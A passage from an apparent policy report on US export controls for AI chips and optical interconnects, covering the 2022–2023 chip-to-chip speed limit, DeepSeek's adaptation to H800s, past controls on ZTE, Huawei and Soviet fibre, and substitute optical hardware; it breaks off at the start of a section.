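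BIS could keep American data centres supplied by licensing parts for modules that Innolight and Eoptolink export, on condition that each company accounts for every signal processor it receives. The accounts would have to be very accurate, because about 3% of Innolight's fast modules would equip a cluster of 100,000 accelerators. Factories discard some modules that fail testing, so a company could hide a diversion of that size by reporting a slightly higher failure rate. Inspectors might have to check the chips in the failed modules.

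A control on optical parts would also have to take effect almost immediately to limit stockpiling. At the 2025 rate of 42 million fast modules a year, manufacturers make the 350,000 modules for such a cluster in about three days. BIS delayed most of its 2023 changes by 30 days, and it defended the faster start of the 2022 controls by arguing that six months' notice would have let Chinese buyers stockpile.

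The foreign direct product rule could cover signal processors made in Taiwan without a new Taiwanese law, although Taiwan's customs data and inspectors would help. Controlling lasers would still require Japan's agreement.

### A wider end-use rule

The smallest legal change would be to add 5A991 and the entries for lasers to the supercomputer rule. BIS could also measure speed in 16-bit or 8-bit arithmetic and drop the rule's limit on physical space. Covering distant sites that train one model together would be harder, because a definition based only on the sites being connected could include most of a large cloud company's data centres.

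A telephone company buying the same modules would not need a licence, so this design interferes least with ordinary trade. Its weakness is that it depends on what the seller knows. One commenter on the 2022 rule pointed out that an operator can quietly expand a computer past the limit after the seller has checked it. BIS replied that it expects sellers to assess the information they receive in the normal course of business, but not to collect statements from every computer user in China.

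That standard may work for large switches, which the supplier often helps to install. It works less well for modules at about $450 each, which a buyer can order in batches through several distributors. Another commenter warned that companies unable to follow complex rules would refuse even legitimate sales to be safe.

### A list of buyers

The commenter who raised quiet expansion asked BIS to publish a list of known supercomputer sites, and BIS said it would keep adding supercomputer organisations to the Entity List. A seller can check a customer's name against a list far more easily than it can check the layout of a data centre. A list also covers slow modules, which a data-rate threshold would have to exempt.

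The companies most likely to build very large clusters in China also do a lot of other business. Alibaba runs cloud services for ordinary companies, and Huawei makes equipment for telephone networks. A complete ban on supplying them would affect that business too. BIS could approve licences for it, but a listed company could then move modules from an ordinary data centre to an AI cluster. Listing Innolight or Eoptolink would be worse for the United States, whose own data centres rely on them.

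A list would probably work best against China if combined with a control on signal processors and EMLs. BIS could license parts for modules meant for export, refuse parts for modules going to named Chinese cluster operators, and require module makers to identify their customers. Chinese makers would have to let American officials inspect their records and factories, but Beijing could forbid this.

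## The 2022–2023 limit on chip-to-chip speed

From October 2022 to October 2023, US chip controls restricted an AI chip only if it met thresholds for both computing performance and the speed of its links to other chips. Nvidia responded by selling Chinese customers chips with slower links, and the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a leading model on them. This limit is the closest real test of an interconnect control, although it applied to the accelerator itself and not to the optical network around it.

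### A limit with two conditions

The October 2022 rule created an entry called 3A090 for the most powerful AI chips, with two conditions. The first was a performance score of at least 4,800, calculated by multiplying the number of operations a chip can perform per second, in trillions, by the number of bits in each operation. The second, according to the law firm Covington (2022), was that the chip could move 600 GB/s or more over all its inputs and outputs, counting both directions but excluding connections to volatile memory.

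The limits closely matched Nvidia's A100, then a standard chip for training. The A100 performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives it a score of 4,992, and its NVLink connections to other chips carry exactly 600 GB/s.

### What Nvidia changed

A chip needed a licence only if it met both conditions, so Nvidia could avoid the requirement by slowing the links while keeping the computing performance. It made the A800 from the A100 this way, and the H800 from the newer H100.

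| Nvidia chip | Performance score | Chip-to-chip links, both directions | Sales to China |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 GB/s | Licence needed since 2022 |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 GB/s | No licence needed until October 2023 |
| H100 | 15,832 | 900 GB/s | Licence needed since 2022 |
| H800 | 15,832 | 400 GB/s | No licence needed until October 2023 |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 GB/s | No licence needed until April 2025 |
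| H200 | 15,832 | 900 GB/s | Licence needed; case-by-case review since January 2026 |

The scores for the A100, A800 and H100 come from *All In* (Goujon and Kleinhans, 2023), an analysis for Rhodium Group. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) gives the H800's link speed and says that Nvidia also reduced the chip's 64-bit performance. The H800 still has the same score as the H100 because the score depends on lower-precision arithmetic. The other figures come from Nvidia's published specifications.

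Nvidia had to keep the H800's chip-to-chip speed well below 600 GB/s because the limit applied to the combined speed of every connection except memory. The H800's 400 GB/s chip-to-chip connection and its 128 GB/s port to the rest of the server add up to 528 GB/s.

Cutting performance instead would have been much more damaging, because Nvidia would have had to remove about 70% of an H100's computing power to bring its score below 4,800. Goujon and Kleinhans note that Nvidia and Intel both released reduced versions of their AI processors within months of the rule.

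The cut in the H800's 64-bit performance probably relates to the supercomputer rule. The cut roughly doubles the number of chips a cluster can hold below that rule's limits, from about 1,500 H100s to about 3,000 H800s, because a cluster of H800s reaches the 32-bit limit before the 64-bit limit.

### How DeepSeek trained on the H800

DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s, in 256 servers of eight. Each chip could send data to the others in its server over NVLink at a nominal 200 GB/s, or about 160 GB/s in practice. Each chip also had its own InfiniBand network card, which could send 50 GB/s to other servers. NVLink was therefore nominally four times as fast as InfiniBand, compared with nine times for an H100.

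DeepSeek's first adaptation was to avoid tensor parallelism during training, because Zhao and colleagues considered it inefficient over the slower NVLink. Without it, each accelerator has to hold larger pieces of the model. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes ways the company saved memory, such as recalculating some intermediate results instead of storing them. DeepSeek divided the layers into 16 pipeline stages and spread each layer's experts over 64 accelerators in eight servers.

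This arrangement put heavy expert traffic on the scale-out network, and DeepSeek reduced that traffic by limiting each token to four servers. For each server, the software adds the token's match scores for the two best-matching experts there. It picks the four servers with the highest totals, then chooses the token's eight experts from those servers. The token crosses InfiniBand once per server, and NVLink carries copies to the accelerators that hold the chosen experts.

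As a rough estimate, if each token chose its eight experts at random, they would be spread across 5.3 of the eight servers on average. Sending one copy per server instead of one per expert therefore cuts InfiniBand traffic by about a third. The four-server limit cuts the remaining traffic by about a quarter.

DeepSeek also reduced the size of each message. It sent tokens to their experts as 8-bit numbers, which halved that part of the traffic, but kept 16-bit numbers for most of the results coming back, which needed more precision. It also tested a more accurate 8-bit format, which Zhao and colleagues dropped because encoding and decoding could add 50 to 100% to the communication overhead.

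Even so, communication between servers took about as long as computation. Accelerators that did one after the other would have spent about half their time waiting. DeepSeek developed a scheduling method called DualPipe that feeds small batches of data into the pipeline from both ends. An accelerator can then work on a batch going forward through the model while it exchanges data for one going backward, and vice versa. DeepSeek reports that nearly all of the expert traffic then took place during computation, though the method requires keeping two copies of the model's parameters in memory.

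Exchanging data between chips also used computing power. DeepSeek set aside 20 of each H800's 132 processor cores to move data between InfiniBand and NVLink, add up results from different experts and convert number formats. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* describes this use of the cores as inefficient and recommends that chip makers build separate hardware for these tasks.

Finally, DeepSeek adapted the cluster's layout. It built eight parallel networks, or planes, and connected one accelerator from each server to each plane. A plane with two layers of 64-port switches can serve 2,048 accelerators, so eight planes can serve 16,384 without a third layer. Zhao and colleagues estimate that the network costs $4,390 per accelerator, compared with $7,500 for a conventional three-layer design. The drawback is that data moving between planes has to pass through NVLink inside a server.

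DeepSeek never filled this network. Zhao and colleagues write that "policy and regulatory constraints" kept the cluster to just over 2,000 accelerators. The supercomputer limit of about 3,000 H800s and the ban on further H800 sales could both have contributed.

### What the slower links cost

DeepSeek's final training run took 2.788 million GPU-hours, which the company valued at $5.6 million. That figure excludes earlier research and experiments, and therefore much of the work of adapting to the hardware.

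DeepSeek's figures show some of the running costs. The 20 communication cores are 15% of each chip's cores. If they could otherwise have done a proportional share of the training, setting them aside lost about 420,000 GPU-hours, worth $840,000. Zhao and colleagues also report that accelerators sat idle for about 2 seconds of each 20-second step, waiting for work to reach their stage of the pipeline.

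The US limit probably caused only a small part of this overhead. An H100 cluster training the same model would also have needed a pipeline and some cores for communication. The four-server limit and the overlap dealt mainly with InfiniBand, which the US limit had not slowed. Zhao and colleagues describe the eight 400 Gb/s InfiniBand cards in each server as compensation for the slower NVLink, but Nvidia's standard H100 server has the same number.

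NVLink had capacity to spare for expert traffic. DeepSeek calculated that in the time InfiniBand took to bring a token to a server, NVLink could deliver it to 3.2 experts within that server. Each token went to eight experts across four servers, an average of only two per server. Of the adaptations, avoiding tensor parallelism follows most directly from the slower links.

In the earlier 400-billion-parameter example, each accelerator sends about 230 GB of tensor-parallel traffic per step. This takes 0.5 seconds at the H100's rated speed and 1.2 seconds at the H800's. If a developer kept using tensor parallelism, with 5.9 seconds of computation per step and no overlap between computation and communication, the H800's slower links would lengthen each step by about 10%.

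No published experiment directly measures how much the slower links reduce training speed. DeepSeek's accelerators sustained 432 teraFLOP/s, or about 44% of their rated 16-bit speed, while Meta reported 38 to 43% for Llama 3 405B on H100s. Comparing these figures doesn't isolate the effect of the links, because DeepSeek did most of its matrix multiplication in 8-bit arithmetic, which the chip can perform twice as fast, and the two models have very different designs.

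Zhao and colleagues ran a controlled comparison, but only of two network layouts for the same H800s. The chips processed 272.8 billion tokens a day on the cheaper, eight-plane network and 272.5 billion on a more conventional one, so the cheaper layout was no slower at this size.

A fair test of the US limit would be to train V3 on 2,048 H100s with software tuned for them. Even that test would not measure any effect on the model's design, because DeepSeek designed V3 around the H800 and might have built a different or larger model with faster links.

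### Why BIS removed the limit

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) dropped the link condition in October 2023. Its *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* (2023) gives three grounds: public comments, recent technological developments and an analysis of the old rule's effect on national security. In the new rule itself, BIS wrote that it had learned of chips outside the controls with "nearly comparable" ability to train AI models. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that BIS removed the parameter Nvidia had designed its chips for China around.

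The limit had also been hard to interpret. One commenter asked BIS to define how exporters should add up a chip's transfer rate over all its inputs and outputs. BIS replied that it was keeping the parameter and had clarified the notes. That reply contradicts both BIS's press release and the new entry.

The replacement is based only on computing performance and chip size, not link speed. A data-centre chip now needs a licence for China if its score is at least 4,800, or if its score is at least 1,600 and its performance density (the score divided by the chip's area in square millimetres) is at least 5.92. The A100's density is 6.04, so BIS again set its limit just below that chip's level. For somewhat weaker data-centre chips, exporters had to notify BIS in advance and wait up to 25 days for a decision.

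The density test was meant to stop buyers from combining many small chips to match a restricted one. Export Compliance Daily, a trade publication, quotes an official describing the concern that companies would "string them together". BIS was therefore still worried about connected chips, but it chose to restrict the chips rather than the connections between them.

The new limits took effect for high-performance chips on 23 October 2023, ahead of the rest of the rule. They did not affect H800s already in China. DeepSeek published V3, which was trained on H800s, fourteen months later, so the gap in the first rule still mattered after BIS had closed it.

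### Bandwidth in the later rules

Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, made the opposite compromise, with less computing performance but faster links. Its performance score of 2,368 was just under one of the new limits, 2,400, and its performance density of about 2.9 was under another, 3.2. The rules no longer limited link speed, so Nvidia restored it to the full 900 GB/s.

The H20 was weak for training but good at running trained models. To generate each token, an accelerator has to read the model's active parameters from memory, and the H20 can read 4,000 GB/s, compared with 3,350 GB/s for an H100. In April 2025 Nvidia told investors that the US government now required a licence to sell China the H20 or any chip that matched its memory bandwidth, its interconnect bandwidth or a combination of the two. The government said it was concerned that the chips could end up in a Chinese supercomputer.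 Nvidia took a charge of about $4.5 billion, mostly for H20 inventory and orders it could no longer use. That summer, the government agreed to let H20 sales resume under licence.

This requirement made link speed a criterion in US policy again, but as one of several that could trigger the need for a licence. Under the 2022 rule, Nvidia could avoid the restriction by slowing the links alone. Slowing the links would not have exempted the H20, because its memory bandwidth would still have triggered the requirement.

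The January 2026 rule relied more on memory bandwidth than on chip-to-chip speed. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) offered case-by-case review for chips with a performance score below 21,000 and total memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s. Those limits include Nvidia's H200 and, narrowly, AMD's MI325X, which scores about 20,900.

Applicants must report link speed. EMSNow's *A Mixed Bag of Chips* lists "interconnect bandwidth" among the specifications that exporters must certify, along with memory capacity and power. According to a press statement from the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026), an independent laboratory in the United States must also test the product, so the government could have the reported speed checked. But neither of the two performance limits applies to link speed. The H200's links run at 900 GB/s, 50% above the old threshold.

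*How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) calculates that the policy could shrink the performance gap between restricted chips and those available to China from 23.6 times to 3.54 times. This 6.7-fold reduction equals the ratio of the H200's score to the H20's.

The January rule also limits exports to China to half of equivalent shipments to American users, whereas the 2022 rule did not limit quantity. *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026) cites an estimate that this would allow just under a million H200s. That would be enough for many large clusters, and the chips' own links would be no slower than those American developers had on the same generation.

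### The optical network kept its full speed

The 2022 limit slowed links that do not use optics, such as NVLink, which joins the eight chips in an H800 server over copper. The InfiniBand network between servers still ran at 400 Gb/s per accelerator, the same speed as in an H100 cluster. BIS did not intend to restrict that network through the chip rule. When a commenter asked about components for routers and switches, BIS replied that the controls were not meant for telecommunications equipment or parts designed for it.

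DeepSeek relied heavily on this unrestricted network. Communication between servers already took as long as computation, so on a network half as fast it would have taken twice as long. DualPipe could then have hidden only about half of the communication behind computation, and training V3 in the same way would have taken nearly twice as long. DeepSeek would probably have changed the design, for example by keeping all the experts for a layer on one server if they fitted in memory. Its success with the H800 is therefore poor evidence that a developer could cope with slow optical links.

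A cut in scale-out bandwidth could do even more harm when a model like V3 answers questions. Zhao and colleagues calculate a speed limit for a model with one expert on each accelerator, connected by 400 Gb/s InfiniBand. Sending tokens to their experts and back limits it to about 67 tokens per second for each user, even if everything else works perfectly. With a tenth of the bandwidth, the same calculation gives fewer than seven. Zhao and colleagues also calculate a limit of about 1,200 for the much faster scale-up network in Nvidia's GB200 rack, though nobody has tested that figure.

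A shortage of optical modules would have hurt DeepSeek less than slow modules, because its cluster needed few of them. Even if every link had been optical, its two-layer network would have needed about 5,100 modules, or 2.5 per accelerator. They would cost about $2.3 million at the average 2025 price.

The chip limit was also much easier to enforce than a limit on modules would be. Nvidia designed both the accelerator and its NVLink connections, so every H800 it sold had the slower links. Chinese module makers would have no reason to slow the modules they sell at home. American suppliers of signal processors would have to follow a US limit, but they could design a product just below it, as Nvidia did.

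## How well other export controls have worked

The limit on chip-to-chip speed lasted a year, and Nvidia designed around it within months. Governments have also directly restricted exports of optical equipment, first to the Soviet bloc and later to two Chinese makers of network equipment. The immediate effects of those controls are easy to document, but the lasting effects are harder to establish because the targets were facing other shocks or were already trying to replace foreign parts.

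### Fibre for the Soviet bloc

During the Cold War, the United States and its allies coordinated their export restrictions through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom). By the end, its 17 members were Japan, Australia and every NATO country except Iceland.

In December 1989 the American telephone company US West announced that it and seven other telecoms companies planned to lay a fibre-optic line across the Soviet Union. The Los Angeles Times' *Trans-Soviet Fiber-Optic Venture to Include US West* reported that the line would be 12,000 miles (about 19,000 kilometres) long, have undersea connections to Denmark, Italy and Japan, and cost $500 million. US West hoped to start in the second half of 1990 and finish in three to five years.

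President Bush and Prime Minister Thatcher personally decided on 5 June 1990 to keep American and British companies out of the project, according to *Export Controls Industrial Policy in Reverse*, a critical history of US policy. Resistance came mainly from the National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications. Much of the world's telephone traffic still travelled by microwave radio, which is far easier to tap than buried fibre.

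The allies then relaxed the limits in steps.

| Date | What Western companies could sell |
|---|---|
| June 1990 | Fibre systems of up to 156 Mb/s to Poland, Hungary and Czechoslovakia, with on-site inspection; less advanced equipment to the Soviet Union |
| March 1992 | Medium-speed fibre systems to the former Soviet republics (agreed in outline) |
| April 1994 | Nearly all telecoms equipment to civilian buyers in China, without an individual US licence |

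The 1992 terms come from *Allies Ease Curbs on Fiber Optics to Ex-Soviet States* (1992), a US government news report, and the 1994 terms from GAO's *Export Controls* (1996), a report by the US Congress's audit agency. The line across Russia remained blocked even when the US government proposed easing the rules for the former Soviet republics. Tech Monitor explained that the proposal still restricted cables passing near military and nuclear sites.

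Allied governments and companies pushed for these changes. West Germany's telecommunications minister argued for the line in Washington. According to *U.S. spy masters prevent sale of optic fibre to Soviets' experts* (Joaniddis, 1991), by October 1991 looser rules were also wanted by the American company AT&T, many in Congress, and France, whose company Alcatel was strong in fibre optics. South Korea, which was not a CoCom member, had reportedly begun its own talks with the Soviets. In 1994 the US Commerce Department concluded that Chinese buyers could already get fast optical-network equipment elsewhere. GAO found that several joint ventures were making it in China by 1996.

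The veto stopped Western companies from starting the line in 1990, but its lasting effect is much less certain. Even without the veto, the line would probably not have opened before 1993, and by then the Soviet Union had collapsed for reasons that had little to do with fibre. The veto may well have preserved American eavesdropping, which was its real aim, but any evidence of that would be secret.

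Western export controls probably did little to hold back Soviet military links. In *A Comparative Assessment of Soviet Optical Communications Capabilities*, written for the US Army, Bower and Esposito (1987) concluded that the Soviet Union could deploy a 5 Mb/s fibre system for missile defence without Western imports. Soviet engineers had demonstrated a short link at 114 Mb/s as early as 1977. The assessment relied on published research and did not consider whether Soviet factories could reliably make the parts in large numbers, which matters far more for a national telephone network than for a few military links. A large AI cluster also needs mass-produced parts, but China's factories already mass-produce optical modules.

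### What officials learned about controlling optics

*An Assessment of the Controllability of Dual-Use Technologies* (Chynoweth, Nesterikhin et al., 1994), a post-Cold War review by American and Russian specialists, noted that vast quantities of optical components fit in a briefcase and called denial "at most a delaying tactic". It also pointed out that a buyer who cannot get fast channels can bundle slower ones, at greater cost and lower efficiency. AI developers could do the same with slower modules.

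The Russian participants wanted cooperation with the West, which gave them a reason to play down what denial could achieve. But the practical points do not depend on their motives. Chynoweth and colleagues thought the equipment that makes and tests optical devices would be somewhat easier to control, since there is less of it and it is harder to hide. They also proposed tracking products by marking chips during manufacture, keeping an international database and making unannounced inspections. Such a system would suit an agreement between states better than a control on an unwilling buyer.

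Rules based on the buyer's purpose were hard for exporters to apply. After 1994, American exporters had to decide for themselves whether a Chinese buyer was civilian, and the regulations did not define the term. AT&T shipped three advanced switches to a joint venture in Guangzhou that was half owned by a company that a Chinese military agency controlled. GAO found that exporters had no guidance on how much military involvement a civilian buyer could have.

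### The 2018 order against ZTE

ZTE, a Chinese maker of phones and network equipment, supplied about a third of China's optical transport equipment, which carries data between cities. In 2017, it settled with Washington over sales of American technology to Iran and North Korea that breached US sanctions. On 15 April 2018, BIS imposed a seven-year denial order, which banned ZTE from receiving any goods subject to US export rules. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Lifts Ban After ZTE Deposits Final Tranche of $1.4 Billion* (2018), BIS acted because ZTE had paid bonuses to employees it had promised to discipline.

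The order worked quickly. *One of the World's Biggest Phone Firms Is Stopping Operations* (Meyer, 2018) reports that on 9 May, 24 days later, ZTE told investors that its "major operating activities" had ceased. Cignal AI found that several optical parts had no source outside the United States, including tunable lasers and wavelength-selective switches, which route different colours of light along different fibres. Japanese optical suppliers also held back while they waited for guidance from their own government, so ZTE could not buy from them the parts they did make.

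The evidence that the order caused this immediate effect is unusually strong for a case of this kind. ZTE stopped doing business within weeks, blamed the order, and resumed after it ended. But the case cannot show what a ban on optics alone would have done, because ZTE also lost its American phone chips, processors and software.

American suppliers suffered too, some much more than others. Acacia, which made optical modules for long-distance networks, got about a third of its revenue from ZTE, and its shares fell by as much as 35% on the news, according to Bloomberg's *Optical Stocks Tumble as Customer ZTE Runs Afoul of U.S. Govt* (2018). Lightwave's *What's next for ZTE, and optical suppliers, after ban?* (2018) reported that NeoPhotonics, a Californian maker of optical parts, had earned only 4% of its 2017 revenue from ZTE and ZTE's supply chain.

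Acacia's revenue for the second quarter of 2018 was $65 million, down 18% from a year earlier, according to the Worcester Business Journal. However, the company's half-year figures imply that revenue had already fallen by about 36% in the first quarter, before the ban, so the ban cannot explain all of that year's decline. Acacia Communications (2019) reported that revenue rose 24% in the fourth quarter and fell 12% over the full year.

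The order ended for political reasons, before ZTE could find substitutes. On 13 May, President Trump said he and President Xi were working to get the company back into business, according to the Benton Institute's *Commerce Dept Lifts Ban on US Suppliers Selling to Chinese Firm ZTE*. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. lifts ban on ZTE* (2018) noted that lifting the ban was a key Chinese demand during the trade dispute. ZTE paid $1 billion, put another $400 million in escrow, replaced its board and senior managers, and accepted American compliance monitors for ten years. The ban ended on 13 July, after 89 days.

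ZTE's revenue fell 21% in 2018, to 85.5 billion yuan, according to Reuters (2019). Its net loss of 6.98 billion yuan is a weaker measure of the ban's effect, because the $1 billion penalty alone cost about 6.6 billion yuan. ZTE (2019) expected to return to profit in the first quarter of 2019. The main lasting effect on the company was probably the monitoring.

The United States had briefly imposed a similar ban on ZTE in March 2016 and eased it within three weeks. Cignal AI links that ban to a build-up of optical components in China over the following year, which the United States had not intended. ZTE and Huawei stopped adding to their stocks before the second ban in April 2018 because they believed the matter was settled, which helps explain why that ban worked so quickly.

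A similar order would have a slower effect on a company that runs AI clusters. ZTE needed new parts every day to make products, while a finished cluster needs only replacements. Cutting off optical parts would mainly affect the cluster's next expansion, unless the operator had already bought the parts for it.

### Huawei after 2019

Huawei had a year to learn from ZTE's experience before the United States put it on the Entity List in May 2019. Huawei's inventories rose from about 97 billion to 167 billion yuan during 2019, according to its accounts. Its revenue still grew by 19% that year. Suppliers could also keep selling it many goods made outside the United States, if those goods contained little American technology.

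Investors expected worse for American optical companies. NeoPhotonics had earned 46% of its 2018 revenue, almost $150 million, from Huawei, and its shares fell by about a third in two days. Its annual sales still rose in 2019 and 2020, then fell by about a fifth in 2021.

In 2020, BIS widened the foreign direct product rule to cover chips made abroad to Huawei's designs, and later that year to cover other companies' chips. TSMC stopped supplying Huawei that September, after a four-month transition period. Huawei's revenue fell by 29% in 2021, to 637 billion yuan. Part of the fall came from selling its Honor phone brand, but Huawei sold Honor because it could not get enough chips.

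There is strong evidence that the 2020 rule caused this damage, because the decline was concentrated in phones, which depended most on advanced chips. The damage would probably have been greater if BIS had not licensed some sales to Huawei. BIS approved licences worth $61 billion for Huawei's suppliers in about five months from November 2020, according to records released by a congressional committee, although approved sales do not always take place.

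Huawei used the time to redesign its products. Its founder, Ren Zhengfei, said in 2023 that the company had replaced more than 13,000 components with Chinese ones and redesigned over 4,000 circuit boards in three years. By 2024, revenue had recovered to 862 billion yuan, about 3% below its 2020 peak. Because of the controls, Huawei lost several years of growth and much of its overseas phone business, but it remained a competitor.

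The controls also seem to have increased investment in Chinese optical chips, though the causal evidence is weaker. Huawei had bought photonics companies in Britain and Belgium in 2012 and 2013. Cignal AI rejected the idea that the 2016 ban on ZTE started China's push for domestic components, because Huawei was already doing advanced optical research. It predicted in 2018 that the ZTE order would not speed up that work. But in 2019 Huawei set up an investment company, Hubble, which later bought a stake in the Chinese laser-chip maker Yuanjie. The timing suggests that US controls encouraged Huawei to support outside suppliers as well as its own laboratories.

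A broader 2024 study by Crosignani, Han, Macchiavelli and Silva, published by the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, gives better statistical evidence on costs to American suppliers. It compared suppliers of newly restricted Chinese companies with other firms. The affected suppliers lost about 2.5% of their market value soon after the controls, roughly $130 billion in total, and did not find enough new customers elsewhere to replace the Chinese ones they lost.

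### Chips and the machines that make them

The chip controls keep China from buying the best accelerators, and equipment controls limit how many it can make. Together they have left China with far fewer advanced chips than American companies have. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. The estimate that Tang and Tran cite, just under a million H200s, is more than twice the number of comparable chips that Chinese factories were expected to make in 2026.

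The shortage also appears in the size of individual sites. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (November 2026) that Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia has about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2. China has plenty of energy, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and its best chips use more power for the same work. But comparing two sites doesn't measure the overall gap between the countries, and Chinese companies can also rent computing power abroad.

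US controls probably caused much of this shortage, since Nvidia dominated the Chinese market before they took effect and Chinese companies wanted its products. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the company's problem was bans on advanced chips, not money. More recent import figures are harder to interpret because Beijing also restricts purchases. Tang and Tran describe reports that China has approved some foreign chips on condition that buyers also purchase domestic ones. Low imports in 2026 could therefore reflect Chinese policy as much as American policy.

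The equipment controls have lasted better at the most advanced level. The Dutch government has kept ASML from shipping extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines to China since 2019. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Chinese researchers had built a prototype that generated extreme-ultraviolet light but had not made working chips, which the Chinese government aimed to achieve in 2028. Even if China meets that target, the denial will have lasted about nine years.

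Controls on older machines came later and had more gaps. Chinese spending on chip-making equipment rose from about $28 billion in 2022 to $50 billion in 2024, according to the industry association SEMI, partly because companies bought ahead of expected restrictions. In 2023 the Chinese manufacturer SMIC was making 7-nanometre phone chips for Huawei with older lithography machines, which required extra steps and produced more faulty chips. Revenue at Naura, China's largest equipment maker, roughly doubled between 2022 and 2024. The controls gave Chinese factories a stronger reason to try Naura's machines, though rising demand and state subsidies would have helped the company anyway.

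Observers disagree about whether these controls have worked. Kessler cited Huawei's low output as evidence that they were working. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, called them a failure in May 2025, saying that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from about 95% to 50% while Chinese rivals grew. Neither man was neutral, since Kessler's agency, BIS, administers the controls and Nvidia loses sales to them. Tang and Tran see little sign that allowing H200 sales has weakened China's drive to replace American technology, which suggests that relaxing controls does not simply reverse their unintended effects.

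These judgements can all be partly right because they use different measures. There is good evidence that the controls reduced the number of advanced chips in China. The evidence that they slowed the progress of Chinese AI models is much weaker, and those models remain only some months behind the leading American ones. Developers can compensate with more efficient methods, rented chips and smuggled ones, and nobody can observe what they would have built without the restrictions. TSMC also made some of Huawei's chips despite the rules. Galeev and Sastry, in *The Cold War History of Export Controls*, say there may be millions of these chips, so Huawei's past sales can overstate how many chips Chinese factories could make alone.

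Chips are currently scarcer than optical links in China, and a developer with few accelerators needs few links between them. A control on optical modules would therefore add the most pressure if China obtained many more accelerators, from its own factories or from American sales.

### Why some controls held longer

Controls lasted longest when buyers had no other source and little time to stockpile. The table also includes a 1982 dispute in which President Reagan tried to stop European companies from using American technology to equip a Soviet gas pipeline.

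| Control | Other sources of supply | Time to prepare | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gas pipeline equipment, 1982 | European and Japanese companies | Contracts already signed | Pipeline finished ahead of schedule |
| ZTE, 2018 | None for some optical parts and phone chips | Almost none | Work stopped within 24 days; ban lifted after 89 |
| Huawei, 2019 | Many goods made outside the United States | A year after ZTE's ban | Revenue continued to grow |
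| Chips for Huawei, 2020 | None for the most advanced chips | Four months | Revenue fell 29% in 2021, then largely recovered |
| Extreme-ultraviolet lithography, since 2019 | None | Little use, as China had no such machines | Still in force |

The success of these controls depended largely on allied support. In the pipeline dispute, European governments told their companies to ignore the American rules, and Japan's Komatsu took over most of Caterpillar's Soviet market. Caterpillar's share of pipe-laying machinery sales there fell from 85% to 15% in ten years, according to *Export Controls Industrial Policy in Reverse*. By contrast, Japanese optical suppliers avoided ZTE even before their government told them what to do.

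Formal alliances did not guarantee enforcement. Galeev and Sastry judge that CoCom worked overall, though with mixed results, and note that only the United States among its 17 members controlled re-exports. The Soviet Union also wasted some of what it obtained because its ministries and intelligence services competed for the same computers. China is better placed to withstand controls than the Soviet Union was because it has large export industries, can retaliate by restricting exports of materials such as rare earths, and is trying to coordinate its local governments more closely.

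Market share alone is a poor guide to whether an export control will work. Dallas's *Rethinking Export Controls* warns of "mirage" chokepoints that look strong because American companies sell most of a product. Controlling such a product works only if the target cannot achieve its goal without it. Signal processors may fail this test even though Broadcom and Marvell dominate the market, because some optical links do not need them.

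A sudden ban on signal processors and the fastest lasers would probably still disrupt Chinese module makers within months. But Chinese companies have had warnings since 2016, and the ban would also cut supplies to American data centres, which would create pressure to lift it. The ZTE order lasted only three months, even though it cost American companies far less than this ban would.

Equipment for making lasers could be a more durable target than the lasers themselves, as Chynoweth and colleagues suggested for optical devices generally. Aixtron of Germany and Veeco of the United States make the reactors that grow crystal layers on laser wafers, so a control would need German support. It would mainly slow the growth of Chinese capacity, and that effect would take years to show. Reactors already in Chinese factories could keep producing lasers as long as their owners could maintain them.

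## Hardware that could replace restricted optics

If China lost access to American and Japanese optical parts, its developers could use copper links, older or simpler modules, and Chinese lasers. Huawei has already built large systems with some of these. The substitutes need more power and equipment, and Chinese suppliers would need time to match the best foreign parts.

### Five substitutes

| Substitute | Reach | Top speed | Power compared with an ordinary module | Cost | Parts a control could still block |
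|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passive copper cable | 1–2 metres | 200 Gb/s per lane | Almost none | Lowest | None |
| Active electrical cable | 2–9 metres | 200 Gb/s per lane at the short end | Up to a third less with signal processors, much less with simple amplifiers | Between copper and optics | Signal processors in the longest cables |
| Multimode module | About 50 metres | 800 Gb/s | Similar | As little as 40% of a long-reach module | Signal processors |
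| Two older modules | Unchanged | 400 Gb/s each | Equal to about 50% more | Up to twice as much | Slower signal processors and lasers |
| Module without a signal processor | Usually shorter | 800 Gb/s | Up to two-thirds less | Lower | Lasers |

Passive copper is the safest substitute for buyers, but it covers very little distance. SemiAnalysis reports that Nvidia's rack of 72 GPUs uses 5,184 copper cables. *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect* (Xu, 2025), a speech by one of Huawei's chairmen, puts the limit for copper at two cabinets.

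Active electrical cables have chips in their plugs that strengthen or rebuild the signal. The longest ones use signal processors, which the United States would presumably restrict too. Omitting the laser also saves only part of the power that an optical module uses, because the signal processor uses more than the laser does. TechPowerUp (2025) reported NVIDIA figures in which the processor uses 20 of a module's 30 watts and the laser uses the other 10.

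Multimode modules send light through a wider glass core, where it takes several paths, so the signal blurs over distance. They use cheap lasers called VCSELs, which need no indium phosphide. SemiAnalysis gives them a reach of about 50 metres and says single-mode modules, which reach 500 metres to 2 kilometres, can cost 2.5 times as much. Fifty metres is enough to connect a row of racks but not the upper layers of a large network.

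Engineers have to carefully match modules that lack a signal processor to the chips at both ends, so a buyer cannot plug them into just any switch. Those chips also draw more power, which offsets some of what the modules save.

### Two slower modules for each fast one

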